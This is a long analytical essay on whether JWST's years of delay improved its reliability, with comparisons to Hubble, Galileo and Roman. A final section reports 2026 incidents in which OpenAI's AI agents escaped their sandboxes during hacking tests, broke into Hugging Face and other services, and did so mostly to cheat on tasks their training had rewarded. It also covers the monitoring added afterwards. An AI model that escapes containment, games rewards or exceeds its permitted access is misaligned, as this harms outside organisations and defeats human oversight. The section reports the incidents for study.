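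Trapped air was the closest thing to a dangerous fault that an earlier launch would have carried. As a rocket climbs, the air under its nose cone escapes through vents. If too much remains when the cone opens, the pressure drops suddenly and air caught in the folds of the sunshield pushes outward on the film. GAO first described the concern in its March 2019 report, five months after the launch date in the 2011 plan. A few months before the report, NASA had begun auditing the connections between telescope and rocket because of an incident on a Falcon 9 flight. That audit may have led to the concern about trapped air, though neither NASA nor GAO connects the two.

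The European partners fitted devices to hold the vents fully open and sealed the cone's honeycomb walls to stop air leaking out of them. Both changes flew on an Ariane rocket in August 2020, but the pressure fell by only about half as much as the project wanted. The project then re-examined its requirement and decided the sunshield could withstand more pressure than it had assumed.

The project relaxed the requirement just after the hardware failed to meet it, which ought to arouse suspicion. There were some grounds for the change, because the original figures were deliberately cautious and the project also strengthened one of the film's five sheets with patches. But in February 2021 the film was still the only risk to mission success that the project rated high overall. If the later estimate was right, the original design might have survived launch, and in that case the vents mainly added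 margin rather than preventing a loss.

### The pandemic and the rocket

In July 2020 NASA moved the launch from March to October 2021, citing both technical trouble and the pandemic. The October 2019 analysis, done before the pandemic, had already implied a launch in July 2021 at NASA's usual level of confidence. That leaves about three of the seven months for the pandemic, technical trouble after October 2019 and extra margin. The new schedule had 86 days of reserve, where Goddard's guidelines suggested about 63, so the pandemic alone probably caused less than three months of the delay.

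A problem with the Ariane rocket threatened to delay JWST further. On two flights the payload had undergone unexpected accelerations as the nose cone separated, and although both satellites reached orbit, the operators suspended flights of that type. In March 2021 NASA officials told GAO that JWST would probably launch later than October as a result. Arianespace, the company that sells the launches, had to demonstrate a correction on at least one of two flights due before JWST's. The telescope had to wait for this, but the wait was useful because a flight with the corrected nose cone is better evidence than any ground test.

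### Known risks and rehearsed responses

NASA projects keep a register of known risks and estimate how likely and how harmful each one is. By February 2021, the JWST project had identified 175 risks and closed 136. Of the 39 that remained, it had accepted 27 as tolerable, was watching four and was still working to reduce eight.

The project expected 26 risks to be open at launch. Engineers could close 18 only after the telescope had unfolded and started working, and the other eight would last for the whole mission. Nine of the 26 could have caused severe damage, including the loss of the telescope, but the project thought all nine unlikely. When it first recorded the 26 risks, it rated one high overall and 11 moderate. By 2021 it rated none high and six moderate.

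The trend is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A rating can fall because engineers fixed something or because they revised an estimate, as with the trapped air. A register contains only the risks people have thought of, so it leaves out embedded problems that nobody has found.

NASA appointed the commissioning manager in October 2018, and he built an organisation to plan for things going wrong. By November 2020 it had written 207 contingency plans, at least seven of which addressed risks on the register that could cause serious harm. The planners could do nothing about some other faults, because nobody on the ground would be able to correct them.

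Between April and September 2020, staff from NASA, Northrop Grumman and the Space Telescope Science Institute also audited the observatory in nine areas to make sure the people who would fly it understood it as built. They identified 152 items to follow up. The planning led the project to install a newer battery, which would give controllers more time to deal with a fault, and software that let them spin and shake the observatory to free a stuck part.

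The plans were more useful because the observatory was stable before the sunshield began to open and between the steps of its deployment. Controllers could therefore stop for a long time to work out what to do, which they can't do during a Mars landing. The project also used the later launch date to add ten activities for the operations team, including rehearsals for deployments and emergencies.

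### How much was extra checking

The largest tests of these years were already planned. The spacecraft went through its test in vacuum and extreme temperatures in May 2019, and the complete observatory passed its final vibration and acoustic tests in October 2020. One extra vibration test that year and delays from electrical faults together used only ten days of schedule reserve.

Checking seems to account for a similarly small share of the cost increase. The 2018 replan set aside $61 million for the board's recommendations and the extra items from the engineers' lists, about 7 percent of the $828 million increase. The percentage is a rough guide, because people already on the payroll did some of the checking.

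Checking contributed far more to reliability than this share suggests. The audit of the sunshield's cables, the corrected tests of its covers and the contingency plans all addressed failures that could have ended the mission. They added little time to the schedule because specialists could study drawings and write plans while technicians repaired hardware. NASA checked more because the launch was already late and a board had told it what to look for.

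Much of this checking did not need a delay. GAO reported that until April 2018, NASA and its contractors found major design problems through integration and testing. Engineers could have audited the drawings in 2016, when the sunshield was under construction and a wrong nut or a badly routed cable was cheap to correct.

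## Where the months went and what the flight record shows

JWST launched on 25 December 2021, 90 months after the June 2014 date in its 2009 baseline. Three changes of plan account for the 88 months of delay that GAO counted up to October 2021. The 2018 replan added 29 months and an extension in July 2020 added seven, which leaves 52 for the 2011 replan. The launch then slipped two more months, from October to December.

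| Part of the delay | Months | Share | Main cause | Where most of the time went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 replan | 52 | 58% | Too little money early on, years of postponed work | Waiting, catching up, 13 months of reserve |
| 2018 replan | 29 | 32% | Human errors, optimistic schedule | Rework, slow assembly, 9.6 months of reserve |
| 2020 extension | 7 | 8% | Technical trouble, the pandemic | Rework, lost working time, 86 days of reserve |
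| Final slip | 2 | 2% | Rocket's nose cone, late shipment | Waiting |

The rocket may not account for all of the last two months of delay. In spring 2021 NASA planned to ship the telescope in August, but according to Gardner and colleagues it did not reach French Guiana until October, the month it was supposed to launch.

The project used most of the reserve in the table for repairs. About 71 percent of the days used from the 2018 replan's reserve by October 2019 probably went to the sunshield's covers and the failed communications hardware. By March 2021, the project had also used more than 40 percent of the 86 days in the 2020 extension, mostly on electrical faults, torn film, patches and the pandemic.

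Added verification took far less time than repairs. The 2018 replan cost about $29 million for each month it added, so the $61 million that NASA set aside for extra checks equals about two months of delay. The checks probably delayed the launch by less than that, because most of them ran alongside repairs.

Nobody can split the 90 months exactly, but a rough guess is that about half went to waiting and catching up on postponed work, and between a fifth and a third went to rework. Added verification took two or three months at most. The rest went to planned work that ran long, such as folding the sunshield.

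### Eighteen months of human error

The Space Review reported in July 2018 that Young's board estimated human errors had added 18 months and $600 million. That is about 62 percent of the 29 months in the 2018 replan and 72 percent of its $828 million, but only about 20 percent of the full 90-month delay. The 2011 replan, which had little to do with careless work, added almost three times as many months as the errors did.

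The two estimates are probably not independent. Young put the cost of delay at about $1 million a day, and 18 months at that rate comes to about $550 million. The board may have multiplied the length of the delay by the daily cost and added something for the repairs.

The 18 months are also hard to reconstruct. Young attributed about six months to the loose fasteners, and NASA attributed three to the damaged transducers and two to the leaking valves. The sunshield tears of October 2017, which a workmanship error helped to cause, added two more. That makes 13 months, so about five must come from smaller mistakes or from disruption caused by the known ones.

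A bigger problem is that the 29 months include 9.6 months of new reserve. If errors took 18 months, only 1.4 months remain for everything else. Yet the first slip, from October 2018 to spring 2019, was at least five months, and its main cause was slow assembly of the spacecraft.

The figures are more consistent if the board counted lost working time, including time the old schedule had absorbed. The 2011 plan had 13 months of reserve, which was gone by mid-2018. Adding those 13 months to the 29-month slip and subtracting the 9.6 months of new reserve gives about 32 months of unplanned work, and human errors would account for about 56 percent of that. This is a reconstruction, and the board may have counted differently.

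The share also depends on what counts as a human error. GAO blamed the loose fasteners on a design change, while Young listed them among the human errors. Attributing those six months to design would cut the delay from human error to 12 months, or about 41 percent of the 2018 replan.

Project officials acknowledged to GAO that some of the problems since integration and test began may have been avoidable.

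### Paying everyone during a repair

Most of the cost of a late repair on JWST was wages, since a part like a loose screw costs almost nothing to replace. Late in a project, most tasks have to happen in order. Engineers cannot run a vibration test on a spacecraft while its covers are off, and they cannot unfold the sunshield while it is waiting for that test. When one task stops, the people assigned to later ones have less to do, but the project still has to pay them.

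By 2021 the project had received all its major hardware, so Northrop Grumman's workforce was its main cost until the telescope left for the launch site. NASA expected that workforce to stay fairly steady in size until the last integration and test tasks were done.

Moving people to other jobs during a repair would save money but risk losing those who knew the hardware, as Northrop Grumman had found when it had to call back some of its designers. Part of the payroll therefore went toward keeping their knowledge on the project.

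The same fault causes a much longer delay when it appears late. The valve repair delayed the project by only two months because other work could continue during it. By the time the fasteners came loose, there was much less other work to switch to.

The cost also fell on other science. In its 2019 budget request, NASA asked for $304.6 million for JWST and expected to need only $197.2 million in 2020 and about $150 million a year after that, because the telescope would be in operation. After the launch moved to 2021, NASA needed $837 million more than it had planned for 2020 and 2021, The Space Review reported. Money set aside for operating the telescope and unspent reserves could cover some of that. Paul Hertz, who ran NASA's astrophysics division, estimated that finding the remaining $490 million might mean delaying a proposed mid-sized mission by three years, which would free $350 million,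 and cutting $140 million elsewhere.

The 2020 extension was cheaper for NASA because it stayed within the existing budget. Northrop Grumman had spent less than expected, partly because it had lost some of its award fee and the pandemic had reduced travel. NASA paid for the extra months from reserves it had already added to the project.

The board estimated that human errors cost about ten times the $61 million NASA set aside for extra checks. If the same checks had come early enough to prevent two or three months of delay, they would have covered their cost.

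### How the telescope performed

The Ariane 5 released JWST 27 minutes after launch, and the telescope unfolded over the next two weeks. All 140 of the sunshield's release mechanisms worked, as did its motors, cables and pulleys. Gardner and colleagues write that there were "almost no unexpected issues" and credit the years of testing and checking. They worked on the telescope, so they are partly judging their own work, but the record of the unfolding isn't in dispute.

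The few surprises were small. The solar panel supplied less power than the telescope was using because of a setting from before launch, so controllers changed it. Some of the sunshield's motors ran warmer than controllers wanted, so they turned the spacecraft slightly to cool the motors. When controllers had no confirmation that one of the sunshield's covers had rolled up, they checked other data before extending the boom on that side. Being able to stop between steps helped each time, and controllers started tightening the sunshield's sheets a day late.

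The telescope's first image, on 2 February 2022, showed every star 18 times because each segment of the main mirror was still acting as a separate telescope. Engineers then moved the segments until they worked as one mirror. McElwain and colleagues report that most segments had landed within a few hundred micrometres of their intended positions and that only one had to move more than a millimetre. Some steps finished up to 13 days behind schedule, but the team could skip a final round of adjustments and completed the alignment on 23 April, one day early.

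The team had aligned the telescope in simulation more than a hundred times, and had held 20 practices of its own and 25 larger rehearsals. Many of these took place during the pandemic, after the 2018 launch date had passed, so the delay probably gave the team more practice. But it would also have rehearsed for a 2018 launch, and McElwain and colleagues do not say how many of the sessions were extra.

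JWST's images are sharper than NASA required. A telescope is diffraction-limited when its images are about as sharp as the wave nature of light allows for a mirror of that size. As a rule of thumb, the total error in the focused light has to stay below about one-fourteenth of the wavelength, so this is harder at shorter wavelengths. NASA required JWST to be diffraction-limited at 2 micrometres, which allowed an error of 150 nanometres. After alignment the error was about 80 nanometres, which makes the telescope diffraction-limited at 1.1 micrometres.

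That comparison makes the telescope look slightly better than it should, because the 2-micrometre requirement applies five and a half years after launch, when dust impacts and ageing will have worn the mirrors, while the measurement describes a new telescope. The delay also contributed little to the sharpness, since the contractors had finished the main mirror's segments by 2012.

The telescope's stability is better evidence that ground testing worked, because engineers had predicted it numerically. In May 2022 the team held the telescope at its hottest angle to the Sun for four days, then turned it to its coldest angle and measured how the focused light changed.

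| Source of the change | Predicted error (nanometres) | Measured error (nanometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Heaters switching on and off | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Plastic skirt and other soft parts around the mirror | 9 | 4.5 |
| Slow bending of the mirror's frame | 17 | 18 |

The first two had caused much larger disturbances in the Houston chamber in 2017, and engineers had predicted that the disturbances would shrink in space. The third was very slightly worse than predicted. Since nobody could test the whole telescope in flight conditions, these results are useful support for the models that NASA relied on instead. Engineers had planned the chamber test, which helped validate the models, years before the 2018 replan.

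The telescope also has far more fuel than it needed. NASA required five years of science and hoped for ten, but Gardner and colleagues expect the fuel to last about 20 years, which they credit to an accurate launch. The launch was planned to leave JWST slightly too slow, because the telescope could not turn around to brake without exposing its cold side to the Sun. JWST had to make up the missing speed with its own thrusters, and the Ariane's accuracy reduced the fuel this took. An equally accurate Ariane could have launched the telescope in 2018. The delay therefore did not add to the fuel supply, though it may have helped protect it, since a badly leaking valve could have wasted fuel.

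### Wear since launch

Space dust has hit the main mirror since the first months of the mission. The worst known hit struck segment C3 between 22 and 24 May 2022. After engineers corrected as much of the damage as they could, the error in the focused light was still 9 nanometres higher than before, according to McElwain and colleagues. About ten similar hits could bring the error to its limit of 150 nanometres.

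Impacts came at the expected rate, but the damage to C3 was worse than expected, even after seven and a half extra years on the ground. The project had fired particles at mirror samples early in development, and after the hit it planned new ballistic tests to understand the risk. It also decided to point the telescope away from its direction of travel where possible from its second year of observing, because the fastest impacts come from the front. The restriction covers about 40 percent of the sky that the telescope could otherwise see at any moment, and the project expected it to reduce impacts by 30 to 40 percent.

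Some segments also tilt suddenly, as they did in the Houston chamber. These tilts have caused most of the loss of sharpness that engineers have had to correct, but they were becoming rarer by early 2023. From July 2022 until then, the telescope always met its requirements, and it met the engineers' own stricter standard about 84 percent of the time.

Gardner et al. and McElwain et al. record only minor faults in the instruments and pointing equipment. Some of the tiny shutters in the near-infrared spectrograph do not work, and one of the wheels that turn the telescope made the image shake very slightly when it spun at certain speeds. NASA had approved all 17 of the instruments' observing modes for science by 10 July 2022.

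These reports cover little more than the first year in space, so they are weak evidence about how the telescope will age. JWST has to meet its optical requirements until the middle of 2027, so in October 2026, nearly five years after launch, even its minimum mission was not yet complete.

### What one success can prove

One successful flight is weak evidence that the delay made the telescope more reliable, because a fairly unreliable telescope would often have succeeded too. Young counted 307 single-point failures. If each of those items were 99.9 percent reliable and failures were independent, the telescope would work about 74 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent per item, it would work about 97 percent of the time, making failure roughly nine times less likely.

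The flight does rule out much worse hardware. If each item had been only 99 percent reliable, the chance of all 307 working would have been less than 5 percent. That is a weak test, since the project's own engineers estimated that the devices that release the folded parts were more than 99.9 percent reliable.

The same reasoning applies to the delay. Suppose the delay either raised the chance of success from 70 to 95 percent or left it at 70, and someone thinks the two equally likely. Out of 100 telescopes in each case, 95 would succeed in the first and 70 in the second. A telescope that succeeds therefore has a 95 in 165 chance of belonging to the first group, so a success should raise that person's confidence that the delay improved the odds from 50 percent to about 58.

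A failure would have been more informative than Webb's success. If the delay helped, five in a hundred hypothetical telescopes fail, and if it did not, 30 in a hundred fail, so a failure would have cut the probability that the delay helped to about 14 percent.

The 70 percent is invented, and the result depends on it. The table keeps the chance of success with the delay at 95 percent and varies the chance without it.

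| Chance of success without the delay | Belief that the delay helped, after one success | Successes in a row needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 3 |
| 50% | 66% | 5 |
| 70% | 58% | 10 |
| 90% | 51% | 55 |

Someone can reasonably learn a lot from JWST's success if they thought it would probably have failed on its earlier schedule, but almost nothing if they thought it would probably have worked anyway. We cannot tell from the flight which estimate was better, because nobody launched the earlier telescope.

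### Which faults needed the delay

The faults that engineers caught before launch are better evidence, because each was an actual hardware defect and the records usually show how it was found. If the extra time made the telescope more reliable by exposing hidden faults, engineers should have found some dangerous ones through work that was not in the earlier plan.

| Fault | How people found it | Already planned? | Possible harm in flight |
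|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying detectors, 2010 | Repeated measurements | Found before the 2011 replan | Faint objects lost in noise |
| Leaking thruster valves, 2017 | Test of the spacecraft | Yes | Shorter mission |
| Snagged sunshield cable, 2017 | First full unfolding | Yes | Loss of the mission |
| Loose cover fasteners, 2018 | Launch-noise test | Yes | Loss of the mission |
| Failed communications units, 2019 | Preparation for a planned test | Yes | Possibly a crippled mission |
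| Faulty release actuator, 2019 | Test firing | Probably | Sunshield held shut |
| Air trapped in the sunshield, by 2019 | Concern about the rocket's nose cone | No | Torn film |
| Weak checks on the repaired covers, 2018–19 | Independent audit | No | Damaged covers |

Six of the eight faults were found without the added audits. One of the other two, the weak checks on the covers, involved a repair that would have been unnecessary if the original fasteners had held. The trapped air is therefore the only dangerous fault in the telescope's original design that engineers clearly found outside the planned tests, and later analysis suggested that the sunshield might have survived it.

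Most of these faults caused delays when they were found, and the same tests on an earlier schedule would probably have found them too. The extra time mainly helped engineers respond to the faults, for example by searching for other cables that might catch.

A list of caught faults has limits as evidence because it leaves out the ones nobody caught. Of the eight, planned or probably planned work found four that could have crippled or ended the mission. If such work catches four of every five faults of this kind, about one more was probably still on board. None appeared in flight, so either the tests caught a larger share, the later audits removed what was left, or the telescope was lucky.

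## Three comparisons: Hubble, Galileo and Roman

JWST is a poor test of what time alone does for a spacecraft, because much of its later delay came from its own faults. Hubble and the Jupiter probe Galileo are better tests. Both were due to fly on the Space Shuttle in 1986, but NASA grounded the fleet that January after the Shuttle Challenger broke apart following launch. Each spacecraft then waited more than three years for a reason unrelated to its condition, and each flew with a serious fault that predated the wait. NASA launched the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, by contrast, on 30 August 2026, months earlier than planned.

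### Hubble's mirror

Two months after Hubble's launch in April 1990, NASA announced that the telescope could not focus properly. A board under Lew Allen, the director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), found the cause in about four months. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) explains that the main mirror was too flat towards its edge. Light from the outer part of the mirror and light from near the centre therefore focused at different distances, a defect called spherical aberration. NASA had required 70 percent of a star's light to fall within a circle of 0.1 arcseconds in radius, but Hubble spread that much light over a circle seven times as wide.

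Perkin-Elmer, which made Hubble's mirror, polished it in cycles, reflecting light off the surface to find errors and then rubbing them away. A sphere is much easier to check than the curve such a mirror needs, so opticians put a device called a null corrector in the path of the light to make a mirror of the right shape look spherical. If the corrector is wrong, they will polish the mirror into the wrong shape and the test will show no error.

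Perkin-Elmer's corrector contained two small mirrors and a lens. The lens was 1.3 millimetres too far from one of the mirrors, although the spacings had to be correct to a hundredth of a millimetre. The finished main mirror matched this faulty template to within 0.014 of a wavelength of light, better than the contract required, but its shape produced an error of about 0.4 of a wavelength, ten times the tolerance.

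The records were too poor for the board to be certain how the lens was misplaced, but it reproduced the likely mistake in the laboratory. Technicians had set the spacing by bouncing light off the end of a metal rod of known length. They had fitted a cap with a small hole over the rod to keep the light centred. Some of the cap's non-reflective coating had chipped away beside the hole, and the light apparently bounced off the cap instead of the rod. The lens then would not reach its supposed position, which should have prompted an investigation, but somebody added spacers to move it further.

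Two other instruments showed the error at the time. One, built to imitate a perfect mirror, revealed spherical aberration whenever Perkin-Elmer used it to align the equipment. The other, a second null corrector made only of lenses, showed the same defect in the finished mirror in May 1981. The company's optical staff blamed both results on flaws in the instruments, because neither was as precise as the main corrector. But both were precise enough to detect the error, which was much larger than their own inaccuracies of about 0.14 of a wavelength for the imitation mirror and 0.02 for the lens corrector. Some of the staff were deeply worried, but their concerns never left the division, which kept even the quality inspectors out of the room where it assembled the test equipment.

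Nobody tested Hubble's optics as a whole before launch. An end-to-end test at full accuracy would have cost about as much as the telescope assembly, since it needed two more mirrors at least as large as Hubble's. Project staff believed a less accurate test would be meaningless, but the board disagreed because even a crude test would have caught an error this large. NASA had paid Eastman Kodak to make a backup mirror, which was tested with different equipment, but nobody compared the two mirrors.

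Perkin-Elmer finished polishing Hubble's mirror in April 1981, so the flaw was almost five years old when Challenger was lost and nine years old at launch. The delay did not expose it, although the evidence was easy to reach. Perkin-Elmer had left the null corrector at the top of its test tower, unused and unchanged. NASA formed the board on 2 July 1990, and on 22 July engineers repeated the test with the imitation mirror. The result was practically identical to one from June 1982 that turned up in an employee's notebook. Engineers could have made the same comparison in 1987, but the mirror had officially passed and nobody had a reason to look.

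If somebody had checked Hubble's mirror again before launch, there would have been time to fix the problem. Kodak's backup mirror was available, and the board had good reason to think its shape was correct. Engineers could also have built correcting optics on the ground, as they eventually did. Hubble needed the kind of repeated measurement that later revealed that JWST's detectors were degrading.

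Schedule pressure contributed to the error in Hubble's mirror in 1981 and 1982, while the work was being done. People were hurrying because the project was already late. Its costs had also risen several-fold, and it was at risk of cancellation. Managers did not act on an urgent recommendation for independent tests, and they abandoned the final review of the mirror data to save money. The four-year wait after 1986 did not help, because by then nobody was working on the mirror.

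Astronauts could repair Hubble because it orbits close to the Earth. The error was the same all the way round the mirror, so other optics could cancel it if engineers knew its exact size. The board therefore avoided any test that might disturb the null correctors, which were the best record of the mirror's true shape. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that NASA hoped to install a replacement camera in the summer of 1993. In December 1993, shuttle astronauts installed a camera with the correction built in and a separate unit that corrected the light for other instruments. JWST could not have had such a repair because it is out at L2.

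### Galileo's antenna

Galileo's main antenna was a mesh dish that opened like an umbrella on 18 ribs. The spacecraft launched in October 1989 with the antenna folded, and it stayed folded for the first part of the flight to protect it from the Sun's heat. On 11 April 1991 controllers commanded it to open. The motors should have finished in less than three minutes, but they stalled after 56 seconds.

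Engineers could not see the antenna, so they worked out its shape from other measurements. The motors had turned the drive screw through about five of its 25 turns, enough to open the ribs by at most 11 degrees if they all moved together. But one rib was casting a shadow on a Sun sensor, which meant it had opened by about 35 degrees. The antenna had opened lopsidedly, and tests on a spare showed that three stuck ribs on the opposite side would explain the measurements.

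The delay often gets some of the blame for the failure of Galileo's high-gain antenna to open fully, on the theory that the antenna lost its lubricant in storage and during road transport. Johnson, an engineer at JPL, which ran the mission, supports the transport explanation in *The Galileo High Gain Antenna Deployment Anomaly* (1994) but does not name storage as a cause. His account begins when the antenna was first folded for launch.

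Two titanium pins on each rib of Galileo's antenna rested in metal sockets, one a cone and the other a V-shaped groove. The pins had a ceramic coating that held a dry lubricant. Folding the antenna pressed the pins into the sockets so hard that the stress in the grooves was about five times what the coating could take, and the coating broke. Trucks then carried the antenna on its side across the United States four times, and the shaking rubbed the pins against their sockets and wore off the lubricant. Vibration tests at JPL wore the same pins further. After launch, the upper-stage rocket shook the bare metal surfaces together in a vacuum, and they seized.

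Ground tests missed this because friction on the damaged pins stayed low in air. The sides of the groove sloped at 45 degrees to the direction in which the pin had to leave, so friction could trap the pin only if its coefficient was greater than one (the tangent of 45 degrees). In air, fresh titanium reacts with oxygen, and the coefficient never exceeded 0.35 even with the lubricant gone. In a vacuum, the coefficient for surfaces already damaged in air could exceed 1.0. The flight antenna had opened successfully in a vacuum chamber because nobody had shaken it there first. Johnson concluded that more tests in air "would only have worn out the drive system".

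The Challenger delay caused two of the four truck journeys made by Galileo's antenna. The antenna travelled from its factory in Florida to California, then back to Florida for a launch in May 1986. It returned to California when the shuttle fleet was grounded and went back to Florida in 1989. Half the road wear therefore came from the delay, but it's uncertain whether the antenna would have opened without the delay. The pins that moved most on the trucks also moved most in the vibration tests, so wear from the trucks cannot be separated from wear from the tests.

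The evidence about the sockets is better. The cone-shaped ones made the same four journeys, went through the same tests and waited just as long, but their lubricant survived because they were under less stress. NASA's communications satellites offer another comparison, since Galileo's antenna was based on theirs. All ten of the satellites' antennas had opened by the end of 1993. They used only cone-shaped sockets and put about a third of the force on the pins. For all but the first two, engineers also fitted freshly lubricated pins just before launch and sent the antennas by air. The first two opened without new pins, which suggests that the gentler design mattered most, though two antennas are a small sample.

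NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1997) also attributes the failure of Galileo's antenna to the design of the mechanism that held its ribs. Delay probably made an existing fault worse. JWST's sunshield carried a similar risk because handling wore the film.

Controllers had few ways to free the ribs. They turned Galileo towards and away from the Sun seven times so that heating and cooling might loosen the pins, swung another antenna against its stop six times to jolt the structure, and pulsed the motors. They could not close the antenna and try again, because its motors were not wired to run in reverse. The mission went ahead with a much weaker antenna, and Johnson expected new data compression and the on-board recorder to save 70 percent of the mission's objectives.

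Replacing the lubricated parts just before launch, a small precaution Johnson suggested, might have prevented all this. The antenna was back in California for part of the wait, but as with Hubble's mirror, nobody knew at the time that there was a reason to replace the parts.

### Whether Roman was early

Roman is a wide-field infrared telescope with a mirror the same size as Hubble's and a field of view at least a hundred times larger. It launched about eight months before May 2027, which Jalopnik's *NASA Completes The Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope* gives as the originally planned date, but the project's history shows that this was not the original date.

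| When | Expected launch | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Mid-2020s | More than $2 billion |
| 2019 | 2025 | $3.2 billion |
| March 2020 | – | At most $3.934 billion, with five years of operations |
| August 2026 | Launched on 30 August | About $4 billion or $4.3 billion |

Roman missed its earlier target by at least eight months but beat its later commitment. As with JWST, how well it kept to schedule depends on which date it is measured against, though Roman's slip was small compared with JWST's.

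Roman probably came in under its final budget but slightly over its first one. Universe Today's *Roman Rises! Five Things to Know About NASA's New Space Telescope* describes a $4.3 billion mission that was under budget, while *'What a glorious dawn launch'*, a Space.com article from launch day, puts the total at about $4 billion. Both figures are above the 2020 maximum. NASA probably raised the budget to $4.3 billion after 2020 and now expects to spend closer to $4 billion.

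An early launch is also less remarkable than it sounds. If NASA held Roman to its usual standard, a 70 percent chance of meeting both its date and its cost, the project was more likely than not to meet both.

### Why Roman had an easier time

NASA administrator Jared Isaacman credited "disciplined execution", according to ExecutiveGov's *NASA's Roman Telescope Launches Successfully*, but that phrase is too general to trace to any particular lesson from JWST. Goddard managed both telescopes and Teledyne made infrared detectors for both, so some experience presumably carried over. Two early decisions on Roman correspond to problems the 2010 panel identified in JWST, whether or not managers had JWST in mind.

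In April 2017, three years before approving construction, NASA asked independent reviewers to check that Roman's cost matched its scope. They told the project to simplify to meet a $3.2 billion target, and the project announced reductions in January 2018. JWST had no comparable correction before its 2009 commitment.

Roman also received money early, at a stage when JWST had been short of it. Congress gave Roman $90 million for 2016, when NASA had asked for $14 million. In February 2018 the White House proposed to stop funding the telescope, and a month later Congress approved more for that year than the administration had requested.

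Roman's hardware was easier too. Its mirrors came from a cancelled spy satellite programme run by the National Reconnaissance Office, which offered NASA two telescopes in 2012. The gift covered only a modest part of the mission's cost, but it saved the project years of mirror development. The 2.4-metre primary mirror also fits inside a rocket without folding. Roman's solar panels and lower sunshade opened within about 83 minutes of launch, whereas JWST took two weeks to unfold.

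### Roman's first weeks in space

Roman's commissioning has gone well so far. The main camera's first test image, in September, showed stars as green rings (Live Science, *'We are on our way to groundbreaking science'*, 2026). NASA expected this because the detectors were still in their launch position, far from the best focus. By 2 October the coronagraph, which blocks a star's light to reveal its planets, had made its first observation (Caltech, *NASA's Roman Space Telescope Takes First Coronagraph Instrument Observation*, 2026). On 22 October NASA (2026) announced that the telescope had passed a comprehensive checkout and begun the last phase of commissioning.

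AGI's *Spazio* (2026), an Italian news agency report, says that Roman should reach L2 in early December and that NASA expects to publish the first science images in early 2027. It also says the telescope has fuel for at least 22 years, more than double the planned lifetime, because the launch was accurate and the spacecraft weighed less than expected.

It is too soon to call Roman a success. It had been in space for 53 days when NASA announced the checkout. NASA announced Hubble's flaw 58 days after launch, and Galileo's antenna had been in space for almost 18 months before anyone knew it was stuck.

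### What three spacecraft can prove

Hubble and Galileo each disprove the idea that a few years' wait is enough to make a spacecraft reliable. They are especially strong evidence because their delays were imposed from outside.

Hubble and Galileo can't show how much a delay helps on average, because people remember them for what went wrong. The solar probe Ulysses also lost its 1986 launch to the Challenger accident, but it flew in October 1990 and worked for more than 18 years. Allen's board investigated only Hubble's optics, so engineers may have used the wait to fix other problems that the board didn't examine.

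Roman's success would disprove a different idea, that a large observatory has to be delayed for years before it can work. Roman is weaker evidence than Hubble or Galileo, though, because a simple, well-funded project is likely both to finish early and to work. Its success would not show that JWST, with its untried sunshield, could have launched in 2014 or 2018 and survived.

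## What AI companies did with their pauses in 2026

In 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their work after their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers. The pauses lasted days or weeks, while JWST's delays lasted years, but the same questions apply: what caused the pauses, what the companies did with the time, what they checked before restarting, and whether the fault came back.

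The systems were AI agents, which carry out long tasks by writing code and using other software. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it does well. They usually train and test the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems and often from the internet.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network, then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company did not plan to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents hacked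 four other services.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded it. The fault was much like an embedded problem on JWST, because it entered while the company was building the model and did its damage in a later test.

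OpenAI had also missed warnings. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using the internet without permission. In early July agents overloaded an internal service, so the security team closed the weakness it knew about, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The people leading that response did not know how much the agents had already done, and by 8 July the agents were online again. The software that monitored much of OpenAI's other agent work was not running on these tests.

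OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. It then paused some training for two weeks, including part of the training for Astra, its next flagship model, according to its 1 September post *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused larger RL runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. If that longer pause began on 20 July, it lasted about five and a half weeks. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

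OpenAI had another reason to slow down besides the attack. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI later confirmed that Astra had reached that level, so the company would have needed stronger protection even without the attack.

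*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI began to isolate risky tasks more strictly and removed shared services that agents might exploit. The company also extended its monitoring to all RL training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. The most serious alerts now go to staff, who should stop the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. It will need this computing power for as long as it keeps monitoring, whereas the JWST project paid for its extra checks once.

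Much of the work applied protections OpenAI already had. The company believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. It also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack.

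By 1 September OpenAI had also built a test from the July attack. It gave models the hardest of the original tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 56 percent of trials when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The post does not give the number of trials. If OpenAI ran 100, a model that misbehaved 3 percent of the time would still have had about a one in 20 chance of never misbehaving in the test, and developers run tasks like these many thousands of times.

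OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the largest run restarted. That run was for later versions, so the release did not depend on it.

### Anthropic's pauses

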